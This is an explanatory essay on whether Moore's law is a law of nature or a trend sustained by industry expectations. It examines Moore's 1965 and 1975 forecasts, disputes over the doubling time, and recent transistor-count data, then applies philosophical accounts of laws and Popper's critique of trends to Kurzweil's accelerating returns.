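# Is Moore's Law a Physical Law or a Self-Fulfilling Expectation, and What Follows for Kurzweil's Accelerating Returns

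## Moore's 1965 forecast and the question it raises

Moore's law is the claim that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year. He changed it to two years in 1975. People have since applied the name to almost anything in computing that grows by a steady percentage, and a few have based forecasts about the whole future of technology on it. How far to trust those forecasts depends partly on what causes the doubling. Physics plays a much smaller part in Moore's original argument than the word "law" suggests.

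### Transistors, chips and wafers

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A small current or voltage at one terminal turns a larger current between two other terminals on or off. A computer does logic and arithmetic with many such switches, wired so that the output of some sets the input of others. Most transistors are made of silicon, a semiconductor, which is a material whose conductivity manufacturers can tune by adding traces of other elements. The Caltech engineer Carver Mead told Courtland in *Q&A* that silicon is not an especially good semiconductor. Its great advantage is that its oxide is one of the best insulators known.

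In the 1950s, engineers bought transistors individually and wired them by hand to resistors, which limit current; capacitors, which store charge; and diodes, which let current through in only one direction. An integrated circuit, or chip, combines such parts on a single piece of silicon. Hutcheson's *Moore's Law* credits Robert Noyce of Fairchild with seeing that his colleague Jean Hoerni's "planar" manufacturing process made this practical. Moore counted each transistor, resistor, capacitor and diode as one component. A simple logic gate that Fairchild sold in 1962 had seven components: three transistors and four resistors.

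Chip factories start with a wafer, a thin disc of crystalline silicon, which in 1965 was usually about an inch across. Technicians coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, shine light on it through a patterned mask, etch or chemically treat the areas the pattern leaves open, and repeat the process with further masks until complete circuits cover the disc. Then they cut it into "dice", each carrying one circuit. Because every step treats the whole wafer at once, a wafer costs about the same to process whether its circuits have five components each or fifty. A single flaw in the wrong place can ruin a circuit, so some of the dice don't work. The share that do work is called the yield.

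### Doubling, and how to see it on a chart

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, its doubling time is T, and after t years it reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T). Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024 and twenty by about a million.

On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks nearly flat for years and then rises steeply, so it is hard to see whether the pace is steady. On a logarithmic chart, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Moore used a base-two scale, where each step is a doubling, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the number of doublings per year.

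Moore did not say which chips were behind his chart. David Laws, a curator, identified them half a century later from an old photograph and a torn sheet of Moore's notepaper, as he recounts in the Computer History Museum's *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*. The component counts below come from EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*, and the last column shows the counts that exact yearly doubling from one component would give.

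| Year | Components | Logarithm, base two | Exact yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1962 | 7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1963 | 18 | 4.2 | 16 |
| 1964 | 34 | 5.1 | 32 |
| 1965 | 58 | 5.9 | 64 |

The fit is very close, but it rests on only five points from one company's products. Laws's identification of the 1963 chip is a best guess (the photograph shows a part with 33 components, which does not match the plot), and the 1959 point is a single transistor. Leaving out the transistor barely changes the slope, because the component count still rises from 7 to 58, or about three doublings, in three years.

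### The cheapest chip

For its 35th anniversary issue, *Electronics* magazine asked Moore to predict the next ten years of the components business. Chips had a poor reputation at the time. The military was the main customer, and an integrated circuit cost more than the same circuit built from separate parts. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that critics also expected yields to vanish. Factories made single transistors at yields of 10 to 20 percent, so the critics calculated that a circuit with eight transistors, at 20 percent each, would have a yield of 0.2 to the eighth power, or fewer than three working circuits in a million. Moore saw things improving in his own laboratory, and he wanted to convey that chips would become the cheap way to make electronics.

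*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) describes two opposing effects on the cost per component. For simple circuits, a packaged piece of silicon costs about the same however many components it holds, so adding components lowers the cost of each. But each added component can also fail, so yield drops as chips get more complex, and the cost of defective chips adds to the cost of each working one. Past some point the second effect outweighs the first and the cost per component rises again, giving a U-shaped curve when plotted against the number of components.

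A toy calculation reproduces the shape. (Moore estimated his curves; he did not derive them from this formula.) Suppose that one chip costs c to make, and that each of its n components has an independent chance q of being faulty. A fraction (1 − q)^n of the chips will work, so the cost per component in a working chip is

c / (n × (1 − q)^n).

This calculation uses the critics' own multiplication with more favorable numbers. At a fault rate of 10 percent, a one-component chip costs 1.11c per component, a ten-component chip 0.29c, and a thirty-component chip 0.79c. The U-shaped cost curve reaches its minimum near n = 1/q, which here is ten components. At a fault rate of 2 percent, the minimum moves to about fifty components, at 0.055c each. Cleaner manufacturing therefore lowers the cost per component and increases the number of components per chip at which that cost is lowest.

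The cost per component was lowest at about ten components per circuit in 1962 and about fifty in 1965, according to *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995). In 1965, Moore expected the lowest-cost number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with the cost per component falling to a tenth of its 1965 level.

Moore's forecast covered only the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. It gave no rate for the speed of computers or for the largest chip anyone could build. Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that Moore's paper contains two arguments, one from estimated cost curves and one from a chart of actual chips, which Moore treated as if they were the minimum-cost ones. For the 1975 figure, Moore switched from the cost curves to the chart and extended its line for another decade, arriving at 65,000 components. He later explained that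 he could combine the two arguments because costs rise so steeply beyond the minimum that the most complex chip on the market cannot be much more complex than the one with the lowest cost per component.

Ten yearly doublings from the 1965 cost minimum of 50 components give only 51,200. Moore's figure instead fits the line, which starts with the single transistor of 1959 and reaches 65,536 after sixteen yearly doublings.

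The change of evidence matters more than that rounding. Going from ten components to fifty in three years is a fivefold rise, and ten more years at that pace would lead to about 11,000, a sixth of what Moore predicted. This does not refute him, since "about ten" and "about fifty" are rough readings and 8 and 64 would give yearly doubling exactly, but it shows how loosely the cost data fixed the rate. The economics gave a reason for the number of components to rise, but not for it to double every year rather than every fifteen months or every two years. Moore extrapolated that rate from five points.

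### What the forecast took for granted

Moore did check that a chip with 65,000 components was possible. At the dimensions already in use, a transistor fitted into a square two thousandths of an inch on a side. That allows a quarter of a million per square inch, so 65,000 would need about a quarter of a square inch, which even a one-inch wafer could hold. He thought heat would be manageable because a flat chip has a cooling surface near every source of heat. He saw no barrier to yields comparable to the thermodynamic ones that often limit chemical reactions, and no need for fundamental research, writing that "only the engineering effort is needed."

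In Moore's argument, physics allows the doubling to continue until 1975 but doesn't cause it. Engineers have to make it happen, and someone needs a reason to pay them. Moore acknowledged that packages then cost so much more than the silicon inside them that manufacturers had no incentive to improve their yields, which he said they could raise as far as was "economically justified". He even allowed that building large systems from smaller, separately packaged chips might prove cheaper, in which case there would be no reason to make the 65,000-component chip, even though it would be possible.

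Tuomi is more critical of the paper. He reads it as assuming that the costs of design and new factories are negligible, and concludes that it describes an economy in which knowledge is free and demand is infinite. This seems a little unfair to a four-page magazine article, and Moore did say that manufacturers would have to spread their engineering costs over many identical chips or find more flexible ways to design. Still, Tuomi is right that the U-shaped curve includes only manufacturing costs. If design or factories became expensive enough, the cheapest chip to manufacture would no longer be the cheapest to bring to market, and Moore's argument would need to be revised.

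Moore did not take his own number very seriously. He told Courtland (2015), in *The Law That's Not a Law*, that he had made "a wild extrapolation" to show where the industry was going. He also had a commercial motive. Laws (2015), in *Moore's Law@50*, traces the article to an internal Fairchild document that Moore hoped would encourage customers to use the newest chips in their computers.

Others in the industry were guessing too. Moore recalled a 1964 panel of semiconductor executives in New York. One forecast that the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year, another that a single wafer would hold 250,000 gates, and a third that a finished wafer would cost $10. Together, these forecasts meant that the industry could manufacture its entire annual output on 3,000 wafers for $30,000. Moore concluded that "somebody was wrong." The forecast of 250,000 gates, which he had thought ridiculous,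 came true, while the 750 million from the panelist he thought most perceptive turned out to be far too low. With this many forecasts, some were bound to succeed, and people remember the successes, so one good forecast is weak evidence of a deep regularity. Even so, Moore predicted a thousandfold increase, and chips stayed fairly close to his line over the following decade, which is hard to attribute to luck alone.

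### How it became a "law"

The 1965 article never uses the word "law". Microprocessor Report (2005) credits Mead with reducing Moore's technical observations to a simple statement and coining the name. But in an interview quoted on Caltech's *Media* page, Mead could not say whether he or a man named Waller had come up with it: "It sort of bubbled up in the discussion." Accounts usually date the name to around 1975. According to Goncharoff's *Moore's Law* (2015), a query to a mailing list of dialect scholars, the earliest printed use that the Oxford English Dictionary had found by 2015 was in the journal *Science* in 1977. If these dates are right, the forecast was named only after chips had followed it for about ten years.

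Neither man thought the name "Moore's law" described it well. Moore could not bring himself to use it for about twenty years, and he told Courtland it was "not a law in any real respect". Mead told Courtland in a separate interview that it is a law about "the way that humans are". In his view, progress in chips takes enormous effort from many clever people, who will not make that effort unless they expect it to succeed, so the expectation helps bring the progress about. But Mead did not think belief was enough without physical room to shrink transistors. He and his student Bruce Hoeneisen had calculated that a transistor could be about a hundred times smaller than anyone had supposed and still work.

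Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, treats Moore's law as the latest part of a longer curve. His chart *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* plots how many calculations per second $1,000 buys. Integrated circuits are the fifth in a series of computing technologies, or "paradigms", that includes relays and vacuum tubes. Kurzweil argues that when one paradigm runs out, another takes over and the growth continues. His more general law of accelerating returns holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. From this he concludes that machines will far exceed human intelligence and that a "singularity" will come around 2045, a period of technological change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history.

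Moore based his 1965 forecast on a cost curve, a line through five points, and an assurance that engineers could do the work if it paid. He vouched for the next ten years of doubling, and it went on for decades after that, at a slower pace. His argument does not establish a physical law that would justify extending the curve to 2045 the way astronomers extend a planet's orbit. What kept the doubling going, and can a forecast of superhuman machines rest on it?

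## What Moore's law claims and how well it has held

To explain what kept the doubling going, we first need to know what doubled. People use "Moore's law" for at least five claims, some of which have held up much better than others.

### Five claims with one name

| Quantity | Usual doubling time | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 1 year | Moore's 1965 article |
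| Components on the most complex chip | 2 years | Moore's 1975 paper |
| Transistors per unit of chip area | 18 months | Popular books and articles |
| Speed of a processor | 18 months | Common usage by the early 1990s |
| Computing per dollar | 18 months | Economists and politicians in the 1990s |

These quantities can move separately. A manufacturer can double the number of transistors on a chip by making it twice as large, without changing its density. The version of the 486 processor that Intel sold in 1989 ran 20 million instructions per second, and the version it sold in 1991 ran 41 million with the same number of transistors. Prices can collapse because the industry has built too many factories, as happened in the mid-1980s.

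Growth also depends heavily on the doubling interval. In ten years, a quantity grows 1,024-fold if it doubles every year, about 100-fold if it doubles every 18 months, 32-fold if every two years and 10-fold if every three. Tuomi points out that over four decades the gap between one-year and three-year doubling is eight orders of magnitude. One chip on the faster path would then hold as many transistors as 100 million chips on the slower path.

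The most popular figure for the doubling time is 18 months, but Moore denied giving it. "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years," he said in an interview quoted by Tuomi. Moore said an Intel colleague got 18 months by combining the two-year doubling of components with the rise in clock frequency, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Tuomi doubts this explanation because the figure was already common in the 1980s, when clock frequencies were rising slowly. Moore did say in 1997 that processor *performance* would double every 18 to 24 months, so his denial applies only to component counts.

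The industry was also inconsistent about the doubling period. In 2001 its official roadmap, a published schedule of the chip technologies needed in each future year, defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months but assumed a doubling every three years in its near-term microprocessor forecasts. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) put the actual pace over 40 years at one doubling about every 24 months.

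### The 1975 revision

Moore returned to his forecast at an engineering conference ten years after making it. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) said that the complexity of chips had roughly doubled every year since 1959, and he asked what had produced the growth. He was now tracking the most complex chips on the market, but he did not mention that his 1965 forecast had been for the chips with the lowest cost per component.

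Moore split the growth into three factors that multiply together. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area. Their lines had also narrowed, from about 25 micrometers wide in 1961 to 5 micrometers in 1975. Halving the width of the lines and of the gaps between them lets four times as many components fit, and on his fitted trend, this contribution was about 32-fold. Together, these two factors account for a 640-fold increase. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device advances", usually called cleverness. Designers had learned to waste less of the chip on wiring and on the barriers that isolate one device from the next.

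The factors multiply, so the fair way to compare them is to count how many of the sixteen doublings each one contributed. A factor's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total, 20 × 32 × 100 = 64,000.

| Factor | Growth, 1959–1975 | Doublings | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer features | 32-fold | 5.0 | 31% |
| Cleverness | 100-fold | 6.6 | 42% |

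Later authors report the last share differently. Tuomi quotes the historian Robert Schaller as putting it at roughly a third and corrects him to two-thirds, but neither figure follows from Moore's factors.

The factor of 100 is a little suspect because Moore did not measure it. He divided the 65,000-fold growth implied by yearly doubling by 640. But his example for 1975 was a memory chip with 16,384 bits, and Tuomi notes that Moore's own chart places it at about 32,000 components. With that count, cleverness contributed 50-fold and its share drops to 38 percent. If one counts only the bits, it contributed 26-fold and its share is a third, the same as Schaller's figure. The lower counts also mean that the forecast of 65,000 components by 1975 was one or two doublings too high.

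The breakdown mattered because Moore thought the gains from cleverness were about to run out. The memory chip in his example was a charge-coupled device, which stores bits as packets of charge and passes them along a row of electrodes. It wastes hardly any space because it needs no electrical contacts inside the array. Moore guessed that better layouts could gain at most another factor of four. He saw no reason for the other two trends to slow, since chips were still far from the limits set by atoms and electrons, and manufacturers could keep reducing defects as long as it was profitable. So he expected doublings to slow to about one every two years by the end of the decade.

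His own numbers imply a slightly faster rate, since 640-fold growth in sixteen years is 9.3 doublings, or one every 21 months. "Two years" was a round figure, and Moore said only that the new slope "might approximate" it.

Moore did not foresee that natural background radiation would corrupt the charge in charge-coupled memories, and Intel dropped its version after a few months. The slowdown he had expected around 1980 came almost at once, and chips had fewer components than he had forecast, but he got the new rate about right. He knew what was in development a year or two before outsiders did. Still, he published the slower rate before the slowdown showed up in the data, so it should be treated as a real forecast rather than a correction to a failed one.

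### Which chips go on the chart

Moore's 1975 chart has a few points from the early 1960s, a cluster from the early 1970s, and none from 1965 to 1968, although the industry was busy in those years. Moore explained in 1979 that he had struggled to find any product from that period whose complexity came close to the potential limit.

Moore's reasons, as Tuomi recounts them, were that packages had too few wires to connect a very complex chip to anything, and that customers wanted a different circuit for every job. Moore remembered discussions about how to design, make and test several hundred new part types a week, in volumes of perhaps 10 to 100 each. No one could recover design costs at those volumes. The pocket calculator and the memory chip solved the problem. The calculator needed only about four chips and sold in large numbers, and the memory chip is easy to design because it repeats one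 small cell thousands of times.

By 1979, Moore was describing an upper limit on the number of components per chip. Most of the Intel chips of 1977 and 1978 on his new chart had between a tenth and a thousandth of that limit. Plotting the limit makes sense for someone interested in what factories can do, but it makes the law hard to refute, because a year in which no chip comes near the line appears only as a gap in the chart.

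Readers soon lost sight of this. Moore had labeled his chart as the component count for "complex integrated circuits". In 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with him, reprinted it in *Science* as "circuit complexity versus time of introduction", which made it look like eighteen years of uninterrupted growth in chips generally. The curve would sag in the middle if it included the missing chips from 1965 to 1968.

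The kind of chip the law described also changed. Moore wrote his main papers on the trend in 1965, 1975 and 1995, each time as the industry was moving on to a new kind of product, and his claim changed with it. In 1965 he addressed when chips would become cheaper than separate parts. By 1975 that was settled, and he argued from chip area, line width and layout. In 1995 he plotted only processors and dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor behind a single transistor. Some writers in the early 1980s had treated the law as a rule about DRAM alone. The law is easier to uphold if it can be applied to whichever product is doing best.

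DRAM allows a cleaner test than most chips because its design changes so little. A line fitted to the transistor density of 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s has a doubling time of about 26 months and explains 76 percent of the variation, which is a decent fit with a good deal of scatter. Memory chips were also growing in area, so the number of bits per chip rose faster than density. According to Tuomi, DRAM makers offered 16-kilobit chips in 1976, introduced the one-gigabit chip in 1999 and expected to make it in volume in 2003. That is sixteen doublings in bits per chip over 23 to 27 years, or one every 17 to 20 months, close to the 18 months wrongly attributed to Moore.

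As the choice between 1999 and 2003 shows, these charts also depend on how a chip is dated, and few charts of Moore's law specify which date they use. In a worse case from Tuomi, the 16-kilobit DRAM belongs in 1976 if one goes by when customers could first buy it, and perhaps in 1983 if one goes by when manufacturers shipped the most. That seven-year difference is three and a half doublings at the two-year rate.

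### Tuomi and Kurzweil on Intel's processors

Tuomi concluded in 2002 that Moore's law "never was valid". His main evidence on component counts comes from Intel's list of its own microprocessors, beginning with the 4004 of 1971, to which he fitted three separate trends. The number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, closer to every 33 months after the 80386 arrived, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

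Tuomi's figures, which appear to show the trend stopping, describe Intel's catalog better than they describe the limit of what Intel could make. He included every model, and Intel kept releasing new versions of a processor with few or no extra transistors (the Pentium II came in 18 variations). A line through all of them is flatter than a line through the most complex chip of each year, and jumps between processor families can fall in the gaps between his three trends.

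But Tuomi's endpoints give one doubling every 24.5 months. The 4004 of 1971 had 2,250 transistors by Intel's figures, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million, which is 14.2 doublings in 29 years. Tuomi calculates that the Pentium 4 was only about 10 million transistors short of a two-year doubling from 1971, while an 18-month doubling would have required 1.4 billion more than it had.

Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003 that transistor counts had doubled 13 times in 26 years, or once every two years. This rate holds as a long-run average, and Tuomi's own data support it. The claim that Moore's law "never was valid" is much too strong for the 1975 version, though it is fair for the 18-month version as applied to processors.

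Kurzweil's average obscures how unevenly transistor counts grew. Doubling exactly every two years from the 4004 would have produced 9.2 million transistors in 1995. An Intel Pentium at that time had nearly 5 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The Pentium II of 1997 had around 40 percent of the transistors that a two-year doubling would have produced, and the average doubling time from the 4004 to that chip was 27 months. Three years later, Intel had nearly caught up with the two-year pace.

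It caught up largely by putting memory on the processor. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds the data a processor is about to need, and Intel had been selling much of it on separate chips. Tuomi describes a Celeron processor that had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998 and 19 million in a second version a couple of months later, because Intel had added cache. Most of the Pentium 4's transistors were also cache. This is consistent with Moore's law, which is about the number of components, whatever they do. But it is a problem for anyone who uses transistor counts to measure how much thinking a chip can do, because memory cells are the easiest transistors to add.

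### Processor speed and the price of computing

Intel rated its processors in millions of instructions per second until 1995. On that measure, Tuomi finds that performance grew roughly tenfold in the first ten years, doubling about every three years. The rate was similar in the following decade, but the fit was poor. These figures don't support the claim that processor speed doubles every 18 months.

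Instructions per second is a crude measure, though, because one instruction can handle a single bit or a thousand. Clock frequency is no better, because the number of instructions completed per cycle varies. The processor in the original IBM PC took 12 cycles on average to complete an instruction, and by 2002 processors could complete three or more in one cycle. The industry turned to standard test programs, but manufacturers soon wrote software that seemed tailored to the tests, so the testers had to keep replacing them. Computing power depends on the task, so it has no single measure and no single doubling time.

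Price is even harder to measure. The median price of a desktop computer in the United States roughly doubled between 1976 and 1990 and had fallen back to about its 1978 level by 1999. Computing still got cheaper, because the 1999 machine was so much better. Economists therefore estimate what each improvement is worth. Suppose a computer with a 100-megahertz processor costs $500 more today than an otherwise similar one with 60 megahertz. If last year's 60-megahertz machine cost what the faster one costs now, they count the year's progress as worth $500. Doing this for many features gives a quality-adjusted price.

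Tuomi collected such estimates and converted them into halving times, but he used the wrong formula. If a price falls by 41 percent a year, 59 percent of it is left after one year, so the halving time t solves 0.59^t = 0.5, which gives 1.3 years, or 16 months. Tuomi got 24 months, which is how long something *growing* by 41 percent a year takes to double. The table below corrects his figures and adds chip prices from his paper that he left as yearly rates.

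| Product and period | Yearly fall in quality-adjusted price | Halving time in Tuomi | Corrected halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computers, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktop computers, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Desktop computers, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Personal computers, 1995–2000, another method | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |
| Memory chips, 1974–1979 | 41% | – | 16 months |
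| Memory chips, 1980–1985 | 37% | – | 18 months |
| Memory chips, 1986–1996 | 19% | – | 39 months |
| Microprocessors, 1985–1996 | 35% | – | 19 months |

The correction somewhat weakens Tuomi's case. He wrote that the evidence did not support a halving every 18 months, but memory chip prices fell that fast for about a decade, and desktop computer prices fell faster in the late 1990s if the faster estimate is right. His claim that prices followed no steady exponential is better supported. The corrected halving times range from 16 to 45 months, and the extremes come from two estimates for almost the same computers in almost the same years. The adjustment fails when a machine gains a new use, such as connecting to the internet, because no older machine has that feature for comparison.

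He is also right about what people could have known around 1990. Most studies available then found that prices fell by 20 to 30 percent a year, which means they halved every 23 to 37 months. People who were already quoting an 18-month halving time for the price of computing did not get that figure from those studies.

Kurzweil also said in his 2003 reply that the cost of a transistor had halved every 1.6 years. That is 19 months, the same as the corrected figure for microprocessors in the table, so it is quite believable. But the figure covers only chips, and Tuomi's complaint was partly about computers. A buyer also pays for a screen, a disk and software, and Tuomi cites the engineers' joke that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster. Cheaper transistors are good evidence of cheaper computing, but they don't establish how fast the cost of computing fell, which is the rate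 Kurzweil's century-long chart needs.

### The record up to 2026

Moore's law is "definitely slowing", according to Jonathan Koomey, who studies the environmental effects of information technology. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) presents results from a new database of processors that he and colleagues at MIT built. His main graph covers central processing units (CPUs), the main general-purpose processors in most computers, from 1975 to 2025. It compares the geometric mean of each year's transistor counts (an average on a logarithmic scale, which limits the influence of a single giant chip) with a line that doubles every two years. The CPUs have fallen behind that line.

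MIT released the database on November 17, 2026 (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). It also covers graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. It should become the best public record of the trend, since anyone can now check it. However, Koomey's graph has the same limitation as Tuomi's. It averages the CPUs of each year, so it describes typical products, while Moore's 1975 claim was about the most complex ones. If manufacturers start selling more small, cheap processors, the average will grow more slowly even if the best chips improve as fast as before.

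A less authoritative analysis reached the opposite conclusion. The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026) is an automated regression on Wikipedia's table of microprocessors from 1970 to 2026. It estimates a doubling time of 2.12 years over the whole period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.05 to 2.20, which excludes two years. The difference is small in any one decade, but over 56 years it leaves chips with a third of the transistors that exact two-year doubling would give them. Transistor counts can therefore fall visibly below Moore's line and still grow almost exponentially.

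When the analysis splits the chips at their median year, the doubling time is 2.08 years for the earlier half and 2.44 for the later half, which would cut a decade's growth from 28-fold to 17-fold. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and The Stochastic Parrot treats the slowdown as unconfirmed. That is reasonable, but the lack of a significant difference isn't evidence that the pace held, because the later chips scatter so widely around their trend that a moderate slowdown would be hard to detect. Time explains 88 percent of the variation in the earlier half but only 35 percent in the later half, probably because "microprocessor" now covers everything from phone chips to server chips many times their size.

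Transistor counts on top-end chips are still rising fast. The anonymous compilation *54 Years of Data* (2026) lists 80 billion transistors for Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, and 208 billion for its B200 from 2024, which is a doubling in 17 months. Over the 53 years from Intel's 4004, which had 2,250 transistors, to the B200, the count doubled every 24 months on average, very close to the rate Moore predicted in 1975.

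But the B200 is two pieces of silicon joined in one package. Each piece has about 104 billion transistors, only 30 percent more than the H100, and at that pace a doubling would take over five years. Two products are far too few to establish a rate, and counting one piece instead of the whole package barely changes the long-run average (25 months instead of 24). Still, the comparison shows that the recent doubling time depends heavily on what counts as a chip. Cerebras, another manufacturer, sells a processor that takes up most of a wafer and has 4 trillion transistors. Moore's 1975 wording seems to cover it, though he was plainly not thinking of wafers that are never cut into separate chips.

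The 24-month average also switches from one type of product to another to follow the best performer, as Moore's charts did when they moved to memory chips. It starts with a CPU, the 4004, and ends with a GPU, the B200. Counting only CPUs shows Koomey's slowdown. So the doubling time is now about two years for the largest packaged processors, longer for typical CPUs, and possibly much longer for a single ordinary-sized piece of silicon.

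None of these counts includes cost, which was the point of the 1965 version. The cost of a transistor is the cost of a unit of chip area divided by the number of transistors in that area. For decades, density rose so fast that the cost of the area hardly mattered. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) reports that manufacturing cost per unit area has recently risen. If that cost rises by 20 percent while density doubles, a transistor gets 40 percent cheaper instead of 50, and if the cost also doubles, the transistor gets no cheaper. Manufacturers could then keep doubling the number of components on a chip as long as customers would pay for it, but they would no longer have the economic reason Moore gave for doing so.

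## How a law of nature differs from a trend

Manufacturers will keep doubling the components on a chip only while they have a reason to pay for it, whereas gravity doesn't depend on anyone's decisions. That is most of what people mean when they deny that Moore's law is a real law. The distinction is harder to make precise than it looks, and philosophers still disagree about what a law of nature is. However, their main accounts lead to the same conclusion about Moore's law.

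### Gold spheres and uranium spheres

Philosophers have traditionally expected three things of a law. It should hold everywhere and always. It should not mention particular times, places or firms. And it should support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. Most people accept that a dry match would light if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does, because they assume nature is regular in this respect.

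Moore's law seems to fail the second test, since it describes one industry on one planet since 1959. But failing the test may not disqualify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* gives Galileo's law of free fall, by which bodies near the Earth accelerate at 9.8 meters per second squared, as a law that mentions a particular place. A statement can also be made to pass the test by replacing names with descriptions. Tooley (1977), in *The Nature of Laws*, discusses a garden belonging to Smith in which all the fruit are apples. One could replace "Smith's garden" with a description so detailed that only Smith's garden fits it, but Tooley doubts that the new sentence would be a law. "Any industry that etches circuits onto silicon doubles their complexity every two years" has the same weakness, because there has only ever been one such industry.

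Universality does not settle the matter either. The standard illustration, from van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry*, is a pair of sentences:

- No sphere of gold is a mile wide or more.
- No sphere of uranium is a mile wide or more.

Two claims are probably true of the whole universe for all time: no sphere of gold is a mile wide, and no sphere of enriched uranium is a mile wide. The first is true only because nobody has collected that much gold, while the second is true because a chain reaction would blow the uranium apart long before the sphere reached that size. The claims therefore support different counterfactuals. If a civilization with enough of both metals tried to build the spheres, it would succeed only with the gold.

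A regularity can have an explanation, and so be no coincidence, without being a law of nature. Suppose there is no gold sphere a thousand miles across because the universe contains too little gold. The philosopher John Carroll would not count this as a law, because the explanation depends on how much gold the universe happened to have. Six decades of doubling also have causes, but that is not enough to make Moore's law a law of nature if some of those causes are conditions that could easily have been different.

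### Lewis, Dretske and Armstrong

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* sets out two main views of what laws are. On the regularity view, laws only describe patterns in the world, while on the necessity view they are principles the world has to obey.

David Lewis developed the best-known regularity view. On his account, truths about the world can be organized into deductive systems, each with a few axioms from which the rest follow. A system is stronger if more follows from it and simpler if it has fewer axioms, and these goals conflict. For Lewis, the laws are the generalizations that belong to every system with the best balance of the two. The uranium sentence plausibly follows from quantum theory and the nature of uranium, so it needs no extra axiom, whereas the gold sentence would need one and would add almost no strength. Critics reply that "simple" and "best balance"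 depend on human interests. They also point out that some striking facts, such as the planets orbiting in nearly the same plane, would add little complexity to a system even though they result from how the solar system started.

Dretske argued in *Laws of Nature* (1977) that a law can't be just a true generalization, because "every F is G" does not explain why any particular F is G. Dretske, Tooley and David Armstrong took a law to be a relation of necessitation between properties. On this view, being uranium necessitates being less than a mile wide, but being gold does not. Lewis objected that calling the relation "necessitation" does not show that it necessitates anything.

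Moore's law is not a law of nature on either view. A system that already contained the physics of silicon would gain very little from an axiom about component counts on one planet. And being a chip industry can't necessitate doubling component counts every year, because the industry slowed to doubling them about every two years and remained a chip industry. Van Fraassen's position also rules out Moore's law, because he thinks there are no laws of nature.

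An exponential formula does not disqualify Moore's law as a law of nature, because radioactive decay follows the same formula with a negative exponent. After t years, N₀ × 2^(−t/T) atoms are left, where T is the half-life. For carbon-14, T is about 5,730 years, and it would stay the same if every physicist stopped working. The philosopher Marc Lange has made this kind of test more exact. He calls a set of truths stable if they would all remain true under any supposition consistent with the set. "Everyone in this room is sitting" does not belong to such a set, because people would stand up if someone shouted "Fire!" Applying the test to Moore's law means finding the suppositions under which it would also stop being true.

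### Popper on trends

The philosopher of science Karl Popper explained why such suppositions are easy to miss. His book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) argues against the belief that history develops by necessity toward a definite end. He was mainly criticizing political prophets such as Marx, but he also listed "technical progress" among the trends that people mistake for laws.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses eclipses to explain Popper's argument against forecasting history. Most scientific predictions are conditional: if X happens, Y will happen. Astronomers can predict the date of the next eclipse unconditionally only because they also know that the necessary conditions hold. The solar system is isolated by empty space, and its motions repeat. Popper thought that hardly any other system was like this, and that modern society certainly was not. People who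 expect to forecast history as astronomers forecast eclipses make unconditional predictions without knowing that the necessary conditions hold.

Popper also argues, in extracts reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, that a proposed law must be tested on new cases, and that history offers none because it is a single process. Someone who has watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, cannot predict from this that it will become a butterfly. Moore's law has a similar problem because its many data points all come from one industry, whose firms learn from one another and sell to the same customers.

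Popper accepted that trends exist and that people can explain them. Explaining why a thread broke requires a law (threads of this kind break under more than one pound) and a condition (somebody hung two pounds on it). Explaining a trend also requires laws and conditions, so an explained trend lasts only as long as its conditions do. Popper called forgetting these conditions and treating the trend as absolute the "central mistake of historicism." His example is Marx's trend toward accumulating means of production, which we should hardly expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. The remedy is to try to imagine conditions under which the trend would disappear. Popper said historicists cannot do this, and he called their failure a poverty of imagination.

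If one knows the conditions behind the doubling in Moore's Law, one can predict that it will continue while they hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Popper to mean that trends support no predictions, conditional or otherwise, which is too strong a claim about explained trends. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, argues more convincingly that forecasts from trends are unreliable because nobody can be sure of having found all the conditions.

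Popper also argued, in five steps that ayjay quotes, that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can scientifically predict that growth. Anyone who could fully describe what engineers will discover in 2035 would have discovered it already. This looks like a serious problem for Moore's law, which *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) describes as depending on the reliable appearance of ever more sophisticated technical insights.

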